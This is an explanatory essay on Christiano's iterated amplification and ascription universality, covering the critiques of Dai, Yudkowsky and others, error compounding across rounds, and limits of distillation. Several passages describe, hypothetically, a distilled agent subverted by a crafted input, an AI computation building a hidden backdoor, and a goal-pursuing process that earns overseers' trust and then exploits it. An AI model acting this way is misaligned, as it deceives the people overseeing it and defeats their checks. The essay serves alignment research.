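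*Towards formalizing universality* tries to make this precise. Let A be the overseer and C the computation whose knowledge A has to match. C might be the agent together with the process that trained it. We can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions, so we have to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program regularly gives up a pawn to gain three moves, we can say it believes that a pawn is worth three moves. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, we can say it knows that the number is prime.

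Different methods of inferring C's beliefs give different results, so A has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition. Roughly, a reasonable method must not do the difficult reasoning itself.

He can't require A to be more accurate than C about everything, because even learning a true fact makes some beliefs worse. Someone who sees dark clouds on a day that stays dry has learned something true and become more wrong about the rain. The definition therefore depends on the point of view of a person who has to decide whether to trust A. Write E for that person's expectations, Eᴬ for A's, and Eᶜ for the beliefs ascribed to C. A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable statement Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

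E[X | Φ(Eᴬ, Eᶜ)] = E[Eᴬ[X] | Φ(Eᴬ, Eᶜ)].

The left side is the person's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the person then expects A's estimate to be. A suitable Φ is simple and approximate, such as "A's estimate is about 0.7". This helps avoid paradoxes when X depends on what A believes.

For example, let X be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. The person learns that A gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, while C behaves as if the chance were 20 per cent. If A dominates C, the person should estimate 70 per cent. If C's figure leads them to lower their estimate to 60 per cent, they think C reflects information that A doesn't, so A doesn't dominate C.

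No fixed A can dominate every computation, since some C will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, A[C], whose size depends on C, and calls the family universal if each A[C] dominates C. He would like A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, a tree with a budget of kn might dominate a tree with a budget of n, for some constant k.

An overseer that met this condition could safely reward choices it would never have thought of. Suppose the agent chooses plan 1 over plan 2 because the overseer rates plan 1 higher. The overseer must then expect plan 1 to turn out better. We trust the overseer's expectations over the agent's and our own, so we should expect the same.

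The condition also covers deliberate tricks. If C designs a computer with a backdoor that would work, A[C] should know about it. C could still get lucky by relying on an assumption that A considers silly but turns out to be true. Someone who tries a million designs might also find one that fools A. Christiano responds by treating the whole search as C, so that A has to know whatever the search has discovered.

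The definition doesn't suit an overseer who is allowed to read only about ten words. It requires A to know everything that the person judging it knows, so a bilingual judge who hears an overtone in a sentence can't regard a tree that misses the overtone as universal. Christiano noticed this problem and suggested judging such a tree from a similarly limited point of view. But this requires showing that the limited view is good enough, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. He thought this was probably all right but "definitely subtle".

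A commenter objected that people should by default distrust a point of view more limited than their own. Christiano replied with the example of someone who becomes convinced that they would expect good results from an AI if they knew little chemistry. He thought this person should be fairly happy with that, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have seen coming. He attributed this awkwardness to the definition, which he expected to change.

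Christiano doesn't think a tree of copies who could read freely would be universal either, because some of the complicated inputs they received would probably make them behave badly. He needs an overseer who is restricted enough to be safe but still knows everything that matters, and he hasn't shown that one exists.

### The argument that alignment carries over

The case for trusting the distilled agent on any question has four premises:

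1. Copies can reduce every question to simple ones.
2. Every copy answers simple questions safely.
3. The group combines safe answers into a safe answer.
4. The distilled agent gives the answer the tree would give, whatever inputs arrive.

If all four premises are true, the agent's answers are safe no matter who asks or what they ask. The example of a user who asks whether she should sign a 1,000-word contract shows what each premise contributes.

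Suppose the copies can't reduce every question to simple ones. For example, the contract's tone might suggest bad faith, but only someone who reads it from beginning to end would notice. The group can ignore the tone and give her worse advice, or let one copy read the whole contract and risk an attack.

If the copies do split the contract but some simple answers are unsafe, a ten-word clause may be enough to corrupt any copy that reads it. The contract's author can repeat the clause on every page, so splitting the contract exposes more copies to it.

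If combining safe answers isn't always safe, every copy can work honestly while the group still steers the user away from a decision she would want to make herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, raised a related doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He didn't understand how a lot of not very bright agents could produce a powerful understanding unless they were, in effect, running the code of a general AI they didn't understand. He compared them to the person in the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. If the rule book produces a restaurant order, the person's tastes don't affect it. Similarly, the copies' good intentions might not affect what the group does.

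Christiano replied that he wasn't arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wants to build weak agents that don't optimise for anything problematic, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such pressures, and repeat the process. This partly answers the comparison, because designers can study how the copies combine answers. But the reply depends on finding a way to combine the agents that avoids harmful optimisation.

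During distillation, gradient descent favours any network that reproduces the tree's answers well, whether or not it reasons as the tree does. Yudkowsky expects such a network to have odd flaws, so that some inputs look ordinary to it but break the behaviour people thought they had taught it. If the user's contract is one of those inputs, the agent may give her terrible advice even though the tree would have advised her well.

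### A universal tree and the agent trained on it

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, lists an assumption about distillation among its three key assumptions but raises no real objection to that step. It treats whether distillation works as a mostly empirical question, and notes only that the step might introduce a little noise and error. The tree and the agent read the contract differently, so a small average error can still hide a large difference between them.

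A low-bandwidth copy reads about ten words at a time, and testers can check every piece it might see. The agent reads all 1,000 words of a contract at once. If there are 10⁸ permitted ten-word pieces, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ ways to string 100 of them together. Nearly all are nonsense, but training on a million contracts a day for a century would still cover only about 4 × 10¹⁰ combinations. The tree can handle an unfamiliar contract by splitting it into familiar pieces, but the agent has to generalise from other contracts, and nothing in the tree's design ensures that it will do so correctly.

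An attacker could exploit this with a 200-word passage that might cause the agent to recommend signing, even though each ten-word piece is harmless. No copy in the tree would have read the whole passage at once. If the agent then helps H in the next round, the limit on H's inputs still gives some protection because the agent can send back only permitted replies, but a permitted reply such as "yes, sign it" can still be wrong.

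Designers could instead forbid the agent from reading more than each copy does. It would then need at least 100 calls to read the contract, plus more to combine what it found. Users would still need a tree of calls for every long question, so distillation would save much less.

In the discussion below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano explained that under his plan the agent would work with compressed versions of the group's message trees, which whoever supervised the agent could unpack and inspect. Dai wondered how the agent would remain understandable after distillation. He asked whether a translation agent that takes in a sentence and puts out its translation is any less opaque than a network that learned directly from pairs of sentences. Unpacking the messages would reveal what information the agent had, but not how the agent used it.

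The agent can also fall short on ordinary inputs because it can't learn to do everything the tree can do. For example, a tree with enough copies can always determine whether a 600-digit number has a factor below 10³⁰⁰. Each copy splits its range into ten parts and passes them down, and after 300 levels each copy has a single division to try. But iterated amplification would have to train an agent to answer at once for a range of ten possible factors, then 100, then 1,000. With today's methods and computers, training would fail long before the range reached 10³⁰⁰. H would then receive guesses from the agent's copies, and further rounds would add nothing.

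Dai argued that the scheme depends on both meta-execution and machine learning, so a weakness in either makes the resulting AI weak in that area. Unlimited competence in the tree therefore doesn't carry over to the agent. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Christiano claims only that the agent would be as capable as some known machine learning method that isn't aligned. He doesn't claim that it could solve every problem a person can, or safely design its own successors.

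Even if the tree is universal, the distilled agent may still behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. A commenter on the same essay distinguished between defining a target for training and producing a system that pursues it. He thought iterated amplification was a good step towards defining good behaviour for systems far more capable than people. But he found the second problem "super-worrying" for iterated amplification, and probably for every approach based on machine learning. As an example, he pointed out that evolution selects for passing on genes but produced humans, who pursue many other things.

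Another participant in the debates about Christiano's work listed what a scheme with high-bandwidth overseers would need:

- a set of human examples that is small enough to afford but represents every kind of reasoning the system will use;
- a way to reduce all future tasks to subtasks of those kinds;
- agents that know how to split each task into subtasks close to what they have learned.

The critic couldn't see how to meet the third requirement. An agent might have to know roughly what its training covers and choose its subqueries accordingly.

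Relying on copies of the current agent is justified for subtasks on which people have seen it behave well, but larger tasks will also produce subtasks that nobody has seen it attempt. Some informal accounts of the scheme overlook this difficulty. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes the idea that, as long as the current agent does its subtasks safely, the next amplified system can rely on copies of it and concentrate on larger tasks.

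### How small errors compound

Even if the questions stay familiar, small errors in distillation can grow over the rounds. Suppose H makes ten calls to the current agent for every answer, one wrong reply is enough to spoil the answer, and distillation spoils another one in 10,000. If the current agent is wrong with probability f, the probability for the next agent is at most

10f + 10⁻⁴.

If the first agent makes one error in 10,000 answers, this bound rises to 0.11 per cent in round two, 1.11 per cent in round three and 11.11 per cent in round four. If all the errors are independent, the exact figure is 10.5 per cent in round four and 67 per cent in round five.

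Voting prevents this growth under the right conditions. If H puts every subquery to three copies and takes the majority's reply, the voting formula puts the chance of a wrong reply at no more than 3f², so the next agent's error rate is at most

10 × 3f² + 10⁻⁴.

With f = 10⁻⁴, the subqueries contribute only 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the error rate, which stays close to 10⁻⁴ however many rounds follow. Each answer now takes 30 calls instead of ten. Voting on every subquery tolerates more errors than voting only after ten unchecked replies have been combined, but if a new kind of question pushed f above about 3.4 per cent, errors would start to multiply again.

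Voting works much less well if the copies share blind spots, as copies of one network are likely to. Suppose a fraction s of the agent's errors affect all three copies at once. Voting can't remove these, so with ten subqueries they contribute about 10sf to the next agent's error rate. If s is more than a tenth, this contribution alone is larger than f, and the error rate grows from round to round. If half of the errors are shared, it grows about fivefold per round:

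| Round | No voting | Voting, independent errors | Voting, half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 1.11% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 11.11% | 0.01% | 1.6% |

If all the errors are shared, voting makes no difference, and the last column would be the same as the first.

A real system could do better than this, because H might notice that a reply is absurd or reach the right answer despite it. If only one wrong reply in 20 spoiled the answer, the factor of ten would fall to a half, and the error rate would settle at 0.02 per cent without any voting. The experiments with toy problems went well over several rounds, but H could look up true facts in them. When OpenAI's model summarised books, mistakes accumulated on the way up the tree.

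An error in this calculation could be a false statement or a slight tendency to leave out bad news. If each copy passes on an incomplete reply as though it were complete, the omission spreads in the same way, and the user may lack information she needs to correct the system. Retraining on fresh answers from the tree wouldn't help if those answers had the same gap.

### Subtasks that are harder than the task

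Dai next objects that, to reach a skill through amplification, the system may first have to learn a harder one. This objection applies even if distillation makes no errors on anything the agent can learn.

Translation was Dai's main example. A network can learn to translate from many pairs of sentences without explicit grammar, but the agents in a low-bandwidth tree have to learn linguistics to do the same. In 2018, machine learning could produce good translations, but as far as Dai knew, it couldn't learn to use linguistics to rebuild the ability to translate. He concluded that a universal tree might still produce an agent that couldn't compete with an ordinary trained network.

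Language models have since learned to write dictionary entries for words they haven't seen, so this example is less convincing than it was. Predicting a property of a molecule is a harder case, because it may be much easier to learn than the quantum-mechanical simulation behind it. If the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, the tree would first have to discover it.

Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification. Learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself, although the full tree may use an enormous amount of computing time. He pointed out that the scheme would be almost trivial without this restriction, because the people in HCH could do whatever research it takes to build an aligned AI and then let that AI answer the question.

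The repeated shuffle is an example that satisfies the restriction. To find where an item lands after 40 repetitions, H asks about 20 repetitions, which is the same kind of question and easier to learn. In the molecule example, the tree replaces a prediction that a network can learn with a simulation that it may not be able to learn. Both trees could answer their questions equally well, but only the shuffle tree is useful for training.

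Christiano wanted the tree to find whatever structure an ordinary trained network uses to predict the property. Someone in the discussion asked why the overseer couldn't instead train separate models on the measurements, check them with the available tools, and use them as helpers in the next round. This would avoid having to make learned rules safe both inside the tree and during distillation.

Christiano accepted this as a possible outcome, but he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two and that a final scheme was unlikely to do the same safety work in two places. In any version, though, amplification would probably have to reproduce or verify most of the reasoning implicit in the trained model, because otherwise the overseer wouldn't know enough to supervise it. So a separate model can predict the molecule's property without the tree having to learn physics, but the overseer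 still needs the knowledge the model uses.

### Rules that work for no visible reason

Sometimes there is no explicit reasoning for the tree to find. Christiano gives the example of a black box that contains a random circuit of 20 logic gates. Someone can feed in signals and observe the outputs, but eventually they can learn more about the circuit only by guessing and checking. With eight inputs and one type of gate, there are about 10⁴² ways to wire the circuit, many of which compute the same function. Being clever about alignment doesn't reduce the need for this brute-force search.

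A system that learns in this way may learn a rule that works although nobody knows why. It might notice that one word often appears near another, or that pressing buttons in a pattern related to its memory tends to go well. If it can't find out anything about the cause, it has to either act on the correlation or ignore it. Christiano would still call the AI aligned if it acted on the correlation, because a perfectly motivated human assistant who couldn't explain the pattern would do the same, and would sometimes be wrong.

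Getting good outcomes from such an AI also requires assumptions about what it notices. If a plan scores well because it would kill the user, the AI has to notice that the plan involves killing her and understand that this is bad, or at least risky enough to check with her first. Christiano thought people could probably test some of these assumptions, but others would be hard even to state clearly. Some will be false, because a plan can look good for a reason connected with the user's death without the AI having any clue to the connection.

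He left such cases out of his work for three reasons. He saw no clever way to avoid them without making the AI less competitive, a well-meaning human assistant would face them too, and he saw little reason to think they were worse than other mistakes an AI might make. The comparison with a human assistant is reasonable for a single decision, but it is less reassuring for a distilled agent. Every copy of the agent uses the same rule, so a bad one could affect millions of decisions before anyone finds it.

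Christiano worried most about a process that itself pursues a goal. Such a process might give true answers to earn people's trust and then exploit that trust for its own ends. Its answers would look excellent until then, so checking them wouldn't reveal the danger. He thought a process capable of this must have some internal structure, which an overseer could in principle discover. An overseer with ascription universality would know what the process was doing, but ascription universality may be hard to achieve.

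*Towards formalizing universality* considers several kinds of program that a search might find because they predict well:

- A program might reason from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer who can see the training data can check that the rule explains past cases, and then follow the same deductions.
- A program might simulate a room atom by atom, including Alice and Bob, who are in it. The simulation implies a great deal about the two of them, but only in terms of atoms. The overseer needs a way to translate from atoms to people, and can search for one that also explains other known facts.
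- A program might fill a large table with numbers according to a mathematical rule, and use one number to predict whether the stock market will rise. The other entries may correspond to facts about the world that nobody has labelled.

In the last case, the overseer can learn from good predictions that the first number is useful, but not what the remaining entries mean or whether to trust them. Christiano hoped that finding the right interpretation wouldn't be much harder than finding the program. He called this discussion "pretty speculative", and was much more worried about opaque programs that just work than about agents that design other agents by reasoning. If an agent has reasons for trusting its new design, an overseer that understands the agent can learn those reasons too.

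A system that refused to use unexplained rules would avoid these problems but be less competitive. A trading firm whose AI ignored every pattern it couldn't explain would probably lose money to a rival whose AI used them. Dai asked whether a system built from an impoverished overseer could learn enough to attract users and help them compete with people who have malign AIs. If it couldn't, people might choose the less safe systems, and any guarantees from the tree would protect very few of them.

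Christiano proposes looking for a safe version of each useful rule that performs as well as the original, with as little trial and error as possible. To verify the rules, the overseer might inspect the agent's training data or use tools that reveal what its network is doing. He thought that even if the ideal tree was universal, none of the practical designs he listed, including a tree with such tools, was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.
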